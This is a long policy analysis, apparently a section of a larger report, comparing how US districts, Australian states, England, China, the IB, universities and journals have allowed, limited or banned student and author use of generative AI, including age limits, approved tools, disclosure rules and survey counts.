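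The districts that CRPE cites as having acted took different approaches. In Palo Alto, California, superintendent Don Austin compared resistance to AI with early resistance to calculators and urged everyone in the district office to start using ChatGPT. Newark, New Jersey, took a narrower approach and tested Khanmigo, a tutoring chatbot from the non-profit Khan Academy that prompts pupils, diagnoses their errors and reports to their teachers in real time. Giving pupils AI through a product that a school had chosen and a teacher could monitor became a common compromise.

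### What permission looked like in writing

Chicago and Houston each published a guidebook in 2024 and consulted the same New York company, AI for Education, which has helped more than 40 districts write guidelines. Its chief executive, Amanda Bickerstaff, told Mills Rodrigo that rules and teaching about AI have to go together. Both guidebooks reflect that view but give pupils rather different instructions.

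Chicago's school district encourages pupils to use approved AI tools as a "co-pilot" and to double-check the output. Its list of permitted educational software includes AI products but not ChatGPT or Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. However, the district's guidebook also gives the minimum ages set by the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots, so pupils could mistakenly think they may use these tools once they are old enough.

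Houston's rules depend on the pupil's age. Pupils under 14 can learn about generative AI and use pre-approved tools for classroom assignments under staff supervision. From 14 they can use approved tools with a parent's consent and the teacher's permission. Houston has also arranged for teachers and pupils to have ChatGPT Edu, an education version of the chatbot, whereas Chicago's list excludes ChatGPT.

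Orange County, Florida, adopted its policy only in summer 2026. Pupils may use AI for research but may not submit graded assignments that AI produced, and teachers must work out the guidelines for their own classrooms. "It's like building a plane while we're flying," said school board member Maria Salamanca at the meeting that approved the policy.

The districts' rules differ for the student described earlier, who has a chatbot outline her essay, writes every sentence herself and then has it correct the grammar. Chicago probably allows this if the chatbot is on the list and she checks its work. Houston requires a parent and a teacher to agree first if she is fifteen, and allows it only in class, under supervision, if she is thirteen. Orange County's wording seems to leave both steps to her teacher's judgment, because a corrected essay is not obviously one that AI "produced", and an outline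 might or might not count as research. Alliance, a district of 3,000 pupils in Ohio, drafted a stricter text in 2023. Without a teacher's permission, pupils could not use AI to "create, compose, generate, or edit" work they submit for a grade. That rules out the grammar correction but may allow the outline, since she does not submit it.

The policies differ in practice when a teacher has said nothing. In Houston and under Alliance's draft, pupils may not use AI without permission, at least for the uses those rules name. Orange County's pupils know they cannot hand in a machine-written essay, but for most lesser uses they depend on a teacher's written instructions.

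### The states and the federal government

States mostly advised districts, and California's guidance opens with the statement that it is "in no way, required to be followed". In January 2024, North Carolina became the fourth state to publish a guidebook. By August 2025, education departments in 27 states had issued guidance, according to Ballotpedia's *AI guidance issued by state departments of education*, and a year later Mills Rodrigo counted 35 states with official guidance or policies. The documents cover similar topics, chiefly privacy, bias, academic honesty and "AI literacy", meaning an understanding of how the technology works and where it fails.

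The states gave teachers no consistent advice on AI detectors, software that estimates how likely it is that a machine wrote a text. Hawaii and Washington cautioned against them, Mississippi told teachers to use them cautiously, and most of the other states did not mention them. The California Department of Education has since given districts a more definite model policy, which lets staff and pupils use only AI that the district has authorised and forbids penalties based solely on a detector's result.

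Some states went further and required policies. Ohio, for example, passed a law that gave every district until 1 July 2026 to adopt one. The John Locke Foundation, a free-market think tank in North Carolina, prefers guidelines to mandates because board policies are harder to change as the technology develops. That is a fair point about wording, but federal figures that the foundation also quotes suggest that voluntary advice left many schools without a policy. In December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, 31 percent of public schools had a written policy on pupils' use of AI, 18 percent planned one, 30 percent had neither a policy nor a plan, and 20 percent did not know.

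President Trump's executive order of April 2025, "Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth", called for "promoting the appropriate integration of AI into education". It set up a task force, directed resources to teacher training and told the National Science Foundation to give priority to training that expands the use of AI. Google, the chip-maker Nvidia and Elon Musk's company xAI were among the firms that pledged support. None of these measures determines whether a pupil may use AI to write an essay. In August 2026 the Education Department wrote to schools about limits on classroom technology and, according to K-12 Dive, treated limits on devices as ultimately a local decision.

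### Permission without guidance

Early surveys suggested that rules were spreading quickly. In March 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology (2024), a non-profit in Washington, published a poll in which 72 percent of teachers said their school had asked for their views on pupils' use of generative AI, up from 40 percent the previous August. The figure was 83 percent in schools that generally permitted AI and 67 percent in schools that banned it. Most teachers also said their districts had adopted guidance and training. But Piedmont Exedra's *Distrust, detection & discipline* (2024) pointed out that the guidance lacked clear instructions on what to do when a teacher suspects that a pupil has used AI to cheat.

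More recent figures are much lower. Mills Rodrigo cites a Gallup poll from early 2026 in which 18 percent of teachers reported any formal guidance from school administrators on how to use AI tools, and a 2025 survey in which 60 percent of educators called their district's policies unclear. Guidance is unlikely to have vanished in two years. The pollsters seem to have asked different questions, roughly whether a district had a rule and whether teachers had received guidance. A district can post a policy on its website without ever telling teachers how to apply it.

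In a recent survey by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children and technology, seven in ten teenagers said they used AI for schoolwork, while 44 percent said they had received guidance on when to use it and when not to. More than a third of the users had therefore received no guidance, even if everyone who received it was a user. Fewer than a third of the teenagers had discussed with a teacher in class what AI is and how it works, although "AI literacy" comes first in most of the state documents and was the purpose of the federal order.

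In August 2025 the school board of Miami-Dade County, Florida, directed its superintendent to develop guidance with a tiered framework for teachers to apply to classroom tasks and assignments. A year later the district had not published the framework. In the meantime it had given its high school students and teachers access to Gemini, Google's chatbot.

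## School systems in other countries

State governments run Australia's public schools, so a few ministers could block ChatGPT across whole states and later agree on common terms for allowing it again, whereas American districts lifted their bans one at a time.

### Australia's state bans

New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, barred ChatGPT from its state schools before Queensland and Tasmania did the same in late January 2023. Pearlman (2023), in *Australian states block ChatGPT in schools*, reported that the authorities feared cheating in assessments and homework. Education experts largely opposed the bans and compared them to banning Google. By April, Western Australia and Victoria also had bans, according to SSTUWA, the union for state school teachers in Western Australia.

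The Australian bans covered state schools, so private schools could keep using the chatbot. Teachers in Western Australia could also use it outside school, for instance to prepare teaching materials. Pupils' access therefore depended on the kind of school they attended as well as on whether they could use the chatbot at home.

South Australia instead let its schools use AI but barred pupils from using it for graded work, a rule that deals with cheating directly, unlike a block. In July 2023 the state announced an eight-week trial of its own chatbot in eight schools. According to the South Australian Department for Education's *Nation-leading trial in SA schools*, the chatbot runs on the same technology as ChatGPT but has tighter privacy controls and extra protection for pupils who look up something that might put them at risk. Martin Westwell, the department's chief executive, wanted to encourage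 AI "with safeguards" to give young people experience of it, according to the Premier of South Australia (2023).

The department also said South Australia was the only Australian jurisdiction without a ban. If so, the two mainland territories also had restrictions, like the five states on the union's list.

### The national framework

In February 2023, weeks after the first bans, Australia's education ministers declared generative AI a national education priority and agreed to develop a framework for schools to replace the bans. New York began looking for rules only after it had dropped its block.

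A taskforce of officials from every state and territory, the Catholic and independent school sectors and the national education agencies wrote the text. Ministers approved it on 5 October 2023, and the Australian Department of Education (2023) published it on 1 December. The vote was unanimous, according to a Guardian report reproduced in AACRAO's *Artificial intelligence such as ChatGPT to be allowed in Australian schools*. Jason Clare, the federal education minister, gave much the same reasons as American superintendents. He said ChatGPT was "not going away" and that private schools and pupils doing homework were already using it, so "we're playing catch-up".

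The National AI in Schools Taskforce's *Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Schools* (2023) contains six principles and 25 short statements under them. Several of these are recognisable conditions of use:

- Pupils attribute what they take from AI, and each assignment makes clear how they should or should not use it.
- Schools use only tools that someone has tested, and teachers stay accountable for any decision that AI supports.
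- Nobody may sell pupils' data, and schools seek consent for data collection "where needed".

Schools as well as pupils have to disclose their use of AI. Schools have to tell people when AI affects them and let them question the result, so a pupil whose teacher marks essays with a chatbot should be told and be able to object. Few of the American policies required this much.

The framework has no minimum age, no penalties and no default rule for an assignment that does not mention AI. It describes itself as "aspirational in nature" and is often vague about who has to act. For example, "Generative AI tools are tested before they are used" does not specify whether the state, the school or the teacher does the testing. The states had to settle these matters in their own policies.

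### Access returns, unevenly

States, territories and private school sectors began to apply the framework in the first term of 2024. The Guardian had reported that all Australian schools would allow AI from that year, but at least one government moved more slowly. In December 2023 the ACT Education Directorate (2023), which runs public schools in and around Canberra, was still blocking AI tools on pupils' Chromebooks because of "potential exposure to harmful content". Staff could use the tools on their work computers, much as in Seattle.

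South Australia now has its own chatbot, EdChat. In material from the South Australian Department for Education, a speaker describes the decision on AI use as a red or green light for each task. The light is red if the teacher needs to see how well a pupil writes. The Victorian Department of Education's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* requires schools to direct staff and pupils not to upload or generate images of pupils, staff or parents. Schools must also direct staff not to let AI replace a teacher's own voice in messages to families.

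In June 2025 ministers endorsed the National AI in Schools Taskforce's *2024 Review of the Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Schools*. The taskforce was satisfied with its own work, partly because the framework had anticipated risks such as deepfakes. The review is weak evidence that the framework's conditions work, because the published summary has no figures on cheating or learning. One of the taskforce's projects was still scoping possible research into how generative AI affects learning.

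### New South Wales limits take-home work

On 10 August 2026 Prue Car, the education minister of New South Wales, ordered a review of AI in schools. Michael West Media's *‘Act now’: assessment overhaul to curb AI in schools* (2026) reported that she also asked the state's standards authority to consider a moratorium on unsupervised take-home assessments. Three weeks later the government chose to limit take-home assessments rather than ban them. According to the NSW Department of Education's *New rules for schools on AI in take-home HSC assessments* (2026), a school may set one take-home task, worth no more than 15 percent of the school-based assessment. The rule took effect in the fourth term.

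Pupils in the state take the Higher School Certificate (HSC) at the end of school. School-based assessment makes up half of the final result, so work done at home can now decide at most 7.5 percent of it. According to Quarry's *Nation-leading AI rule change for students a step in the right direction*, Car's reason for the change was that teachers found it very difficult to tell whether pupils had used AI at home. In a survey of nearly 3,400 teachers in the state, published in May, half worried that they did not know how to prevent AI cheating.

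Matt Bower, an education researcher at Macquarie University who contributed to the design of the national framework, supported the limit but still wanted pupils to use AI for feedback before they perform or present in person. He was less sympathetic to a petition for device-free primary schools, which had more than 28,000 signatures, and called the recent debate about devices something of an overreaction. South Australia has since moved towards the petitioners' position with a general restriction on screens. From 2027 it will ban laptops and tablets in public schools up to Year 2, according to Cedar News' *Screen time to be restricted in SA public primary schools* (2026).

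The New South Wales limit lets pupils keep their access to generative AI, unlike the 2023 block, but they can earn few marks for unsupervised work. The limit is closer to South Australia's original rule, except that it does not depend on pupils obeying it.

### The International Baccalaureate: quote it and credit it

The International Baccalaureate (IB), a foundation that provides programmes and exams to schools in many countries, decided against a ban while the Australian states were imposing theirs. In a statement, the IB said the "simplest reason" was that a ban "is an ineffective way to deal with innovation", and predicted that AI would become as ordinary as spell checkers and calculators.

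Under the rule the IB (2023) set out on 27 February, text produced even partly by AI is not the student's own. Students may still include it if they credit the software in the body of the text and list it in the bibliography, as they would with any quotation. Otherwise they are misrepresenting the work as theirs. Students have little reason to quote a chatbot at length, because examiners reward the student's own writing. An essay that is mostly quotations "will not get many, if any, marks", according to the copy of the IB's statement in *IB on AI*.

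This approach works well for honest students, and it required no new offence or list of permitted tools. The IB's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in learning, teaching and assessment* still includes the crediting rule. But because quoted text earns a low mark, dishonest students have a reason to leave out the credit, and plagiarism software is unlikely to detect the uncredited text. The rule is also easier to apply to copied text than to other kinds of help. For example, it is unclear how a student should credit an outline if none of its wording remains in the essay.

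### England: the school decides, the exam boards protect the marks

England never had a national ban. The Department for Education published *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education* on 29 March 2023 and last updated it in August 2025. The first version suggested that schools "may wish to review homework policies", in the words of Tes' *Check homework policy for AI risk, DfE advises schools*, and warned that AI output needs a professional's judgment. Schools decided whether pupils could use a chatbot in class or for homework.

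The firm rules apply to qualifications. Exam boards require candidates to submit their own work, and by October 2023 the Department for Education was reminding schools of their duty to prevent malpractice in formal assessments. An English school can therefore allow as much AI use as it likes in practice essays, but not in coursework that counts towards a qualification. The department also addressed consent for the use of pupils' work.

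The government has since added conditions for the companies that make the tools. It published product safety expectations in January 2025 and expanded them into "standards" a year later, according to Third Space Learning's *Safe and effective use of generative AI in education*. In October, Kenney (2026) reported in *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'* that ministers wanted a certification scheme to help schools choose safe products. They had given few details, and it was unclear whether firms would have to take part.

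Dyson (2026), in *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*, reported that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, would give plans for written coursework "far more scrutiny" as qualifications are reformed. This approach affects how much take-home work new courses will contain, whereas New South Wales cut it back in existing courses.

On 17 November 2026 the education minister Paul Waugh went much further, saying that schools should not use AI chatbots. He was replying to a Conservative question about the "Wild West of AI chatbots" (Tes, *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister*, 2026). His answer seems inconsistent with a policy paper that covers ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot and with safety standards for classroom AI, unless he meant only general-purpose chatbots. A minister's answer is not a rule, so schools still have to work from the published policy.

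### China: limits by stage of schooling

The Chinese Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025) sets the most detailed age rules of these documents. Primary pupils may not use open-ended content generation on their own, though their teachers may use it as a classroom aid. Pupils in grades 7 to 9 may, in moderation, examine the logic of what AI produces. Those in grades 10 to 12 may do exploratory projects that cover how the technology works.

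The primary school rule applies to pupils using AI independently. *Guideline to regulate use of artificial intelligence in schools* (Zou, 2025) includes a photograph, taken two weeks before the ministry issued the guide, of primary pupils in Nantong using AI tools to revise their essays. A lesson like that could probably continue if the teacher ran it.

Local education departments are supposed to keep a "whitelist" of tools that schools may use. Pupils of any age should not simply copy AI text into homework, use AI in tests, or rely on it for creative and personal writing. There is no instruction to cite AI. Teachers must not enter personal data or exam questions and should not rely too heavily on AI-detection software.

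The guide also promotes AI heavily, listing 15 typical uses for pupils, teachers and administrators, and this sometimes conflicts with its restrictions. It bars teachers from having AI answer pupils' questions directly, yet it recommends "AI-powered digital teachers" that answer questions in regions short of staff.

China has since continued in both directions. According to the Macao Government Information Bureau, a later national action plan calls for AI literacy at every stage of education, and Beijing requires at least eight hours of AI teaching a year in every primary and secondary school. The two policies are compatible because learning about AI is different from using it to do one's work.

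### UNESCO's advice

UNESCO published its guidance on 7 September 2023, a month before the Australian vote. The guidance followed a meeting of education ministers from around the world in May. A UNESCO survey found that few institutions had rules of their own at the time.

In its guidance, UNESCO urged governments to protect data privacy and train teachers, and set out requirements for companies that supply AI. It also said institutions should validate a tool before pupils use it. GCED Clearinghouse describes an age limit of 13 for classroom use, while *UNESCO calls for regulations on AI use in schools* (UN News, 2023) refers to governments "considering" a limit. The weaker wording better reflects the guidance's force, since UNESCO can only advise and Australia's ministers adopted a framework with no age limit.

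Other governments have since restricted AI use in schools below about that age. The United Arab Emirates bars children under 13 from using generative AI in schools and allows older pupils to use only approved platforms, according to Gulf News' *UAE sets strict new rules on generative AI in schools*. Pupils may not use a virtual private network to get around this restriction. Norway announced a near ban in June 2026, to start with the new school year in August. Pupils aged 6 to 13 should generally not use AI, and those aged 14 to 16 may use it cautiously under a teacher's supervision, according to South China Morning Post's *Norway enacts near AI ban for junior school pupils* (2026). Test scores had been falling, and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre feared that young children would skip important steps in learning to read, write and do mathematics. By September, Europe had two such bans, according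 to Stan's *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did* (2026).

### Age, tool, teacher or disclosure

An age limit is the easiest condition for a school to apply, and it suits Støre's worry about basic skills. It doesn't help with the problem in New South Wales, where the pupils are in their last years of school and their marks count towards a qualification.

Vetting AI tools, as China, the United Arab Emirates and South Australia do, protects pupils' data and keeps harmful content away from them, but it has little effect on whether they learn. A pupil who has an approved chatbot write her essay gets no more writing practice than one who uses ChatGPT. A district can also vet a tool badly, as Los Angeles did.

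Norway relies on a teacher being present when pupils aged 14 to 16 use generative AI, and China does the same in primary school. This is the only condition that lets an adult see how pupils use the tool, but it takes up teachers' time and doesn't cover homework, which needs another rule.

The IB and the Australian framework both rely on disclosure, which covers homework but works only if pupils are honest. Suppose a sixteen-year-old has a chatbot outline her essay at home and correct the grammar. Under the IB's rule she should credit any wording the chatbot supplied, but nobody may find out if she doesn't. In China she need not declare the help, provided she has not simply copied the result and the task did not call for personal expression. In New South Wales the teacher can set only one such take-home task for the HSC, so undisclosed help from the chatbot can affect at most 7.5 percent of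 her result.

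## Universities: from misconduct to permission set by the instructor, 2023 to 2025

Between 2023 and 2025, many universities let instructors decide whether students could use generative AI in their courses. These included most of the leading American universities that announced a clear position. For schools, a ministry, state or district usually makes that decision.

### Default, instructor, syllabus, acknowledgment

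Under a typical university AI policy, the university sets a default rule, and instructors can depart from it for a whole course or a single assignment. Instructors announce their decision in the syllabus, and students acknowledge any AI they used when they hand in their work.

St. John Fisher University, a small private university in Rochester, New York, has used three versions of such a rule. *From Caution to Adoption* (Sabourin, 2026), by the university's assistant vice president for digital learning, reproduces all three. From autumn 2023, instructors had to copy a common passage into every syllabus and add one of three statements, which prohibited, permitted or required generative AI in the course. Where AI was permitted, students still had to email their plan to the instructor and wait for approval. Anyone who used AI had to disclose it "with enough detail for the professor to understand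 how it was used", cite it, check its facts against reliable sources and take final responsibility for the result.

A year later, the university had concluded that it could not fully stop students from using AI and that one statement per course was too crude. The revised text lets students in every course use AI for private study, exploring course topics and brainstorming. Instructors must list what they require, allow and prohibit for each assignment. The general rule does not fully settle whether a student may have a chatbot outline her essay and then correct its grammar. The outline may or may not count as brainstorming, and the correction depends on her instructor's list.

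Failing to acknowledge a permitted use of generative AI can be misconduct, as at Yeshiva and under UOW College Hong Kong's *Policy on Student Use of Generative AI in Learning and Assessment*.

### Britain: from misconduct warnings to AI literacy

In early 2023 British universities mostly told students what would count as cheating. These universities included eight Russell Group members whose rules the press called bans. On 4 July all 24 of the group's vice-chancellors backed the five commitments in the Russell Group's *New principles on use of AI in education* (2023). Their universities would make students and staff "AI-literate", equip staff to guide students, adapt teaching and assessment to the ethical use of AI, uphold academic integrity, and share what they learned. Tim Bradshaw, the group's chief executive, said AI was already changing work and students needed the skills for it.

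The principles leave departments to apply their university's policy to their own subject, and do not themselves permit AI for any particular task. The Russell Group called protecting this autonomy "vital". All 24 universities had by then reviewed their conduct policies to make clear where AI was inappropriate. They also promised to consider how to keep access fair if the better tools cost money. Finally, they promised to let students ask about specific cases without fear of punishment, which is useful because a student who asks whether her outline was allowed may be admitting to a breach.

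Oxford barred AI tools from assessed work in early 2023 but has since adopted the principles. Its *AI in teaching and assessment* describes AI literacy as a key skill but still warns that AI cannot replace a student's own effort. The principles also spread beyond the group. According to the University of Bath's *New principles agreed for using generative artificial intelligence in education*, Bath's Senate aligned itself with them on 8 November 2023 and called its approach "permissive".

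Misconduct cases still kept rising. Times Higher Education's *Student AI cheating cases soar at UK universities* used freedom of information requests to collect figures from the Russell Group. Suspected AI cases rose from 10 in 2022–23 to 89 in 2023–24 at Queen Mary, University of London, and from 36 to 130 at Glasgow, though some members reported only a handful. The figures are poor evidence that permission encouraged cheating, because ChatGPT did not exist for the first months of 2022–23 and universities probably differ in how hard they look. They do show that universities kept punishing AI use after promising to teach it.

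### Hong Kong: the university reverses its default and buys access

The University of Hong Kong's ban of February 2023 was already a form of conditional permission, since instructors could grant written exemptions. By late March, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Hong Kong education university approves use of ChatGPT in coursework* (2023), the Chinese University of Hong Kong also banned AI tools unless the instructor said otherwise. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology left the decision to teaching staff, and the Education University of Hong Kong approved ChatGPT for coursework.

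The University of Hong Kong's Senate endorsed a new policy in June, and HKU (2023) announced it on 3 August. From September the university would give all teachers and students free access to generative AI, including OpenAI's image generator DALL-E. It would treat AI literacy as a fifth skill alongside oral, written, visual and digital communication. Chen reported in *University of Hong Kong allows artificial intelligence program ChatGPT for students* that, under the new default, students could use AI for assignments unless specifically banned from doing so. In February, AI had in effect been prohibited if an instructor said nothing about it. From September, instructors had to announce their restrictions and explain how students should declare and cite what they used.

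Holliday, who led the group that wrote the policy, said in The Standard's *HKU makes U turn to allow ChatGPT use* that the university had imposed the original ban because it could not then guarantee all students equal access or ensure safe and fair examinations. Buying access for every student addressed the first problem only partly, since each got just 20 prompts a month and those who could pay for ChatGPT themselves still had much more. One student told the newspaper that she might have four or five assignments in a month and would need more prompts. Another already paid for ChatGPT and saw no use for the university's allowance.

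The allowance changed the next year. In *Message from Professor Ian Holliday, Vice-President (Teaching & Learning)*, Holliday (2024) offered teachers unlimited use from September, while students got tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for text, worth about one US dollar a month. Universitas 21 (2025), a network of research universities, describes the 2023 Senate policy as still in force, although teachers had since developed practices that were not in the guidelines. In September 2025 the university made an AI literacy course compulsory for undergraduates.

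### Counting the policies

Lance Eaton, an administrator at College Unbound in Rhode Island, kept the most widely shared early record of course rules in a spreadsheet. In spring 2023 it contained mostly bans. Later that year, according to KSL's *Schools are teaching ChatGPT, so students aren't left behind*, most of its entries encouraged students to use the tools or taught them how. Eaton called the early bans a "knee-jerk reaction".

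The spreadsheet is a useful set of examples but weak evidence of a trend. Instructors volunteer rules they use in class, as Eaton explains to contributors in *Classroom Policy-Guidance on AI Generative Tools*. An instructor who has thought hard about AI is more likely to submit a policy than a colleague who added a one-line ban, so the mix of policies can change even if the policy in the average course does not.

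*Generative AI in Higher Education* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) examined published documents from the top 100 American universities in a national ranking, which came to 104 with ties. The revised version covers documents up to April 2024. No university had banned AI completely. Fifty-seven left the decision to instructors, 10 allowed AI on conditions such as citation, and 37 had no clear position. Of the 57, 27 prohibited AI unless the instructor allowed it, 29 took no position on what applied if the instructor set no rule, and the remaining one may have permitted AI by default.

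McDonald, Johri and colleagues (2024) found a more welcoming attitude in documents they collected from 116 leading research universities in October and November 2023 for *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education*. Of these universities, 63 percent encouraged the use of generative AI, but 54 percent advised staff on designing assignments that would discourage students from using it. At least 20 universities must therefore have done both.

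*Beyond Detection* (Díaz, Linio and colleagues, 2026) covers 91 policies from a collection kept by Western University. The team, at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, marked every theme in each policy. Forty-two allowed AI under certain conditions, 30 usually left the decision to the instructor and 14 contained a total ban. Only three mentioned checking the output for errors, and 13 covered data protection. The collection covers nine countries, but 75 of the policies are American, so it gives little information about the rest of the world.

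Poudyal summarises two wider surveys with similar findings. Parker and colleagues examined 343 universities in five countries and found that instructor discretion was widespread, though the reasons given and the level of detail differed by region. Jin and colleagues studied 40 universities in six world regions and found similar attempts to combine integrity rules with training and the use of AI in teaching.

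### Why the counts disagree

Wang and colleagues found no bans among the 104 universities, while Díaz and colleagues found 14 total prohibitions among the 91 policies. The main reason is probably that the two studies coded policies differently. Wang and colleagues looked for a ban by the university as a whole. Díaz and colleagues recorded a theme wherever it appeared, so a policy could carry several labels, and one that offered "no AI" as an option for some courses might have counted as containing a prohibition.

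Díaz and colleagues also sorted the same 91 policies a second time, giving each university one label. The number counted as delegating the decision fell from 30 to 25. Ten universities were labelled restrictive, including some that only treated unauthorised AI use as misconduct, as most universities that permit AI conditionally also do. The largest group, 29 universities, had set up their own framework or committee, but this label does not indicate whether students may use AI.

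"Encourage" is an equally broad category. McDonald and colleagues applied it to universities that offered classroom activities using AI, and to some others that gave staff several kinds of support and did not discourage use. A university could qualify because of its advice to lecturers, even if its students could not use AI without a lecturer's permission. Another study could classify the same university as prohibiting AI by default, and both classifications would be correct.

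The documents also have different readers. A teaching centre writes for lecturers and offers them a choice of syllabus texts, often one each for embracing, limiting and prohibiting AI, while a conduct code defines offences for students. In 100 of Poudyal's 300 combinations of case and Australian university, the binding rules did not mention generative AI, but guidance pages settled what applied in 88 of those. A researcher who read only the binding rules would have missed these answers.

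### Following the syllabi over several years

Each of these counts covers one period, and comparing them would confuse changes over time with differences between samples. Studies of syllabi from a single university avoid part of this problem and better reflect what students are told.

The largest study covers 31,692 syllabi from a public university in Texas between 2021 and 2025. Igor Chirikov, an education researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, used a language model to classify them. According to Times Higher Education's *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds* (2026), highly restrictive rules eased in every discipline except the arts and humanities. The share of syllabi asking students to attribute their AI use rose from 1 percent in early 2023 to 29 percent by the end of 2025. Academic integrity was still the main concern in 49 percent of syllabi, down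 from 63 percent.

Much of the change consisted of setting different rules for different tasks. Among policies that mention drafting or revising, 79 percent prohibit AI for it. The corresponding figures are 65 percent for reasoning and problem-solving, 20 percent for coding, and 17 percent for editing or proofreading. A student is therefore fairly safe using a chatbot to correct her grammar unless it also rewrites her sentences, which is revising.

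At St. John Fisher, Sabourin's team compared more than 3,300 syllabi from five semesters with the official wording. The share of courses that banned AI outright fell from 57 percent in autumn 2023 to 23 percent in autumn 2025. The 57 percent figure appears to leave out 107 syllabi with no AI statement, and including them would lower it to about 48 percent.

In the first year of the study, the form required instructors to choose one label for the whole course. In autumn 2024 they could choose by assignment for the first time, and outright bans dropped from 52 to 32 percent. Some of that drop must be due to the new form rather than new opinions. The drop from 34 to 23 percent between spring and autumn 2025 is better evidence of changing opinions, because the university changed only its general introduction, which now encouraged thoughtful use. Over the two years, the share of courses that prohibited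 at least some uses of AI barely changed, from 57 to 59 percent, while the share that allowed at least some uses rose from 40 to 71 percent. Instructors seem to have narrowed their bans more often than they dropped them.

Neither study follows individual courses, so new courses and new instructors may account for part of the trend. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the same courses at the University of Michigan between 2016 and 2025. It measures the share of the final grade that came from work students could do with AI out of the instructor's sight, such as take-home essays and problem sets, but does not track AI rules. That share peaked during the pandemic and has been falling since before ChatGPT appeared, though the median is still above its pre-pandemic level.

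A decline in bans is hard to interpret, because an instructor who moves the graded essay into the classroom has less need to forbid chatbots at home. A more permissive syllabus may therefore go with stricter assessment. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues found no robust rise in grades in the courses that relied most on take-home work, and ruled out an average effect above 0.11 points on a four-point scale.

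### Where the boundary is still unclear

Counting policies does not show whether students can tell from them what they are allowed to do. The best test of that is Poudyal's Australian comparison of September 2026, which found 120 of the 300 combinations clearly prohibited and 27 permitted with conditions. A student who read everything her university had published would have remained unsure about the other 153, just over half. In 97 of those, a rule might have applied but its scope was ambiguous, and in 56 the documents gave no supportable answer.

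Universities disagreed most about moderate, honest use. If a student had AI rewrite her language and disclosed it, five universities permitted this on conditions, five clearly prohibited it, eight treated it as a possible breach, and two had no answer. The numbers were the same for a student who kept one AI-drafted paragraph and disclosed it. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because universities may make different choices about what students should do for themselves, but having no answer is harder to defend.

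Poudyal found the rules least settled for a student who uses AI to find sources and then verifies them herself. At 16 of the 20 universities, he could not tell whether this was allowed. For a student who handed in invented references without checking them, he found 11 clear prohibitions and eight possible breaches, because universities have long had rules against fabrication. Rules on authorship and original work apply most easily to text that remains in the essay, and are hard to apply to planning or searching, which leave no text there.

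These are judgments about written rules, and a disciplinary panel might decide otherwise. The line between a clear prohibition and a possible breach is also not sharp, and it accounts for 16 of the 32 cases in which a second reader disagreed with Poudyal.

He compares universities, but instructor discretion, which applied in 204 of his 300 combinations, produces the same variety within a single university. Programming instructors interviewed for *Barriers that Programming Instructors Face While Performing Emergency Pedagogical Design* (2025) had to write their own rules, and one said that students faced "lots of confusion" as they moved between courses. Department meetings had not produced shared guidelines. None of the instructors reported a rule that distinguished paid from free tools, or chatbots from the AI already built into code editors and web search. A student whose editor completes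 her lines of code may therefore be breaking a rule that her instructor did not mean to cover this feature.

Students report less confusion than this suggests. In a 2025 survey that Sabourin cites, 87 percent said they knew when they could use AI tools. Forty-one percent of the respondents credited the syllabus and 35 percent a discussion in class. The survey did not test whether students were right about the rules.

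Universities with no central position on AI were still not uncommon in spring 2026. *A Workshop Series for Effective Use of AI in Uncertain Times* (2026) describes a physics department on a campus that had decided not to make policy statements about AI. Many of the department's instructors were unsure which uses of AI to allow, and some had no course policy at all.

A university can require instructors to state a policy on AI without deciding that policy for them. Under the University of Minnesota's *Syllabus Requirements Policy changes*, in force since July 2026, every syllabus must include a clear statement on AI, and the instructor chooses whether to allow or prohibit its use. Berkeley's law school largely removed that choice in 2026 by prohibiting generative AI for most graded work. Brown University is considering a middle course. In its *Generative AI in Teaching and Learning (GAITL)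 Committee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026), the university promised instructors a range of template policies for the autumn and a campus-wide discussion of whether to adopt a baseline rule for everyone.

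## Journals and publishers: from refusing AI text to requiring disclosure

### The split of January 2023

Rules for students can vary by instructor, but journals, publishers and conferences each set one rule for everyone who submits to them. They had to choose their rules quickly because chatbots were already being listed as authors. According to *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers* (2023), a news story in *Nature*, at least four articles had credited ChatGPT as a co-author by January 2023, including an editorial in *Nurse Education in Practice*.

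Two leading publishers responded in the same week and disagreed. In the editorial "ChatGPT is fun, but not an author", Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, barred text, figures, images and graphics made by ChatGPT or any other AI tool. *Scientific journals ban ChatGPT use by researchers to author studies* (Sankaran, 2023) reported that a breach could count as misconduct comparable to plagiarism or improper manipulation of images. The policy, as quoted by NIEHS, an American research institute for environmental health, is firmer: "A violation of this policy constitutes scientific misconduct." The only exception was for data sets that researchers had deliberately generated with AI as part of a study.

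Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature* and nearly 3,000 other journals, also refused to accept a chatbot as an author, but it let researchers use one. They had to document the use in the methods section or, if the paper had none, in another suitable place. (Sankaran's article lost a "not" and announced that Springer Nature would accept chatbots as credited authors. Slashdot's *Science Journals Ban Listing of ChatGPT as Co-Author on Papers* has the rule the right way round.)

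Other publishers' policies were closer to *Nature*'s than to *Science*'s. Elsevier allowed authors to use AI to improve a paper's language and readability, but not to interpret data or draw scientific conclusions. The JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, discouraged AI-generated text and treated it as reproduced material, so authors had to mark it and name the tool and its manufacturer.

If a biologist had used ChatGPT to draft a paragraph of her introduction, checked every statement and disclosed this in the paper, *Nature* would have allowed it. *Science* would have considered it misconduct, because its policy prohibited AI-generated text even when the author disclosed it.

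### Why a chatbot cannot be an author

The publishers did agree, for much the same reason, that a large language model (LLM), the kind of software behind chatbots, cannot be an author. *Nature*'s policy, which UC Merced's *Nature Statement on Authorship and AI* reproduces, states that authorship "carries with it accountability for the work", which an LLM cannot bear. Someone has to explain a false result, correct the paper and perhaps lose a job over it. David Resnik, a bioethicist at NIEHS and an associate editor of the journal *Accountability in Research*, said, "Some human person has to take accountability for the text".

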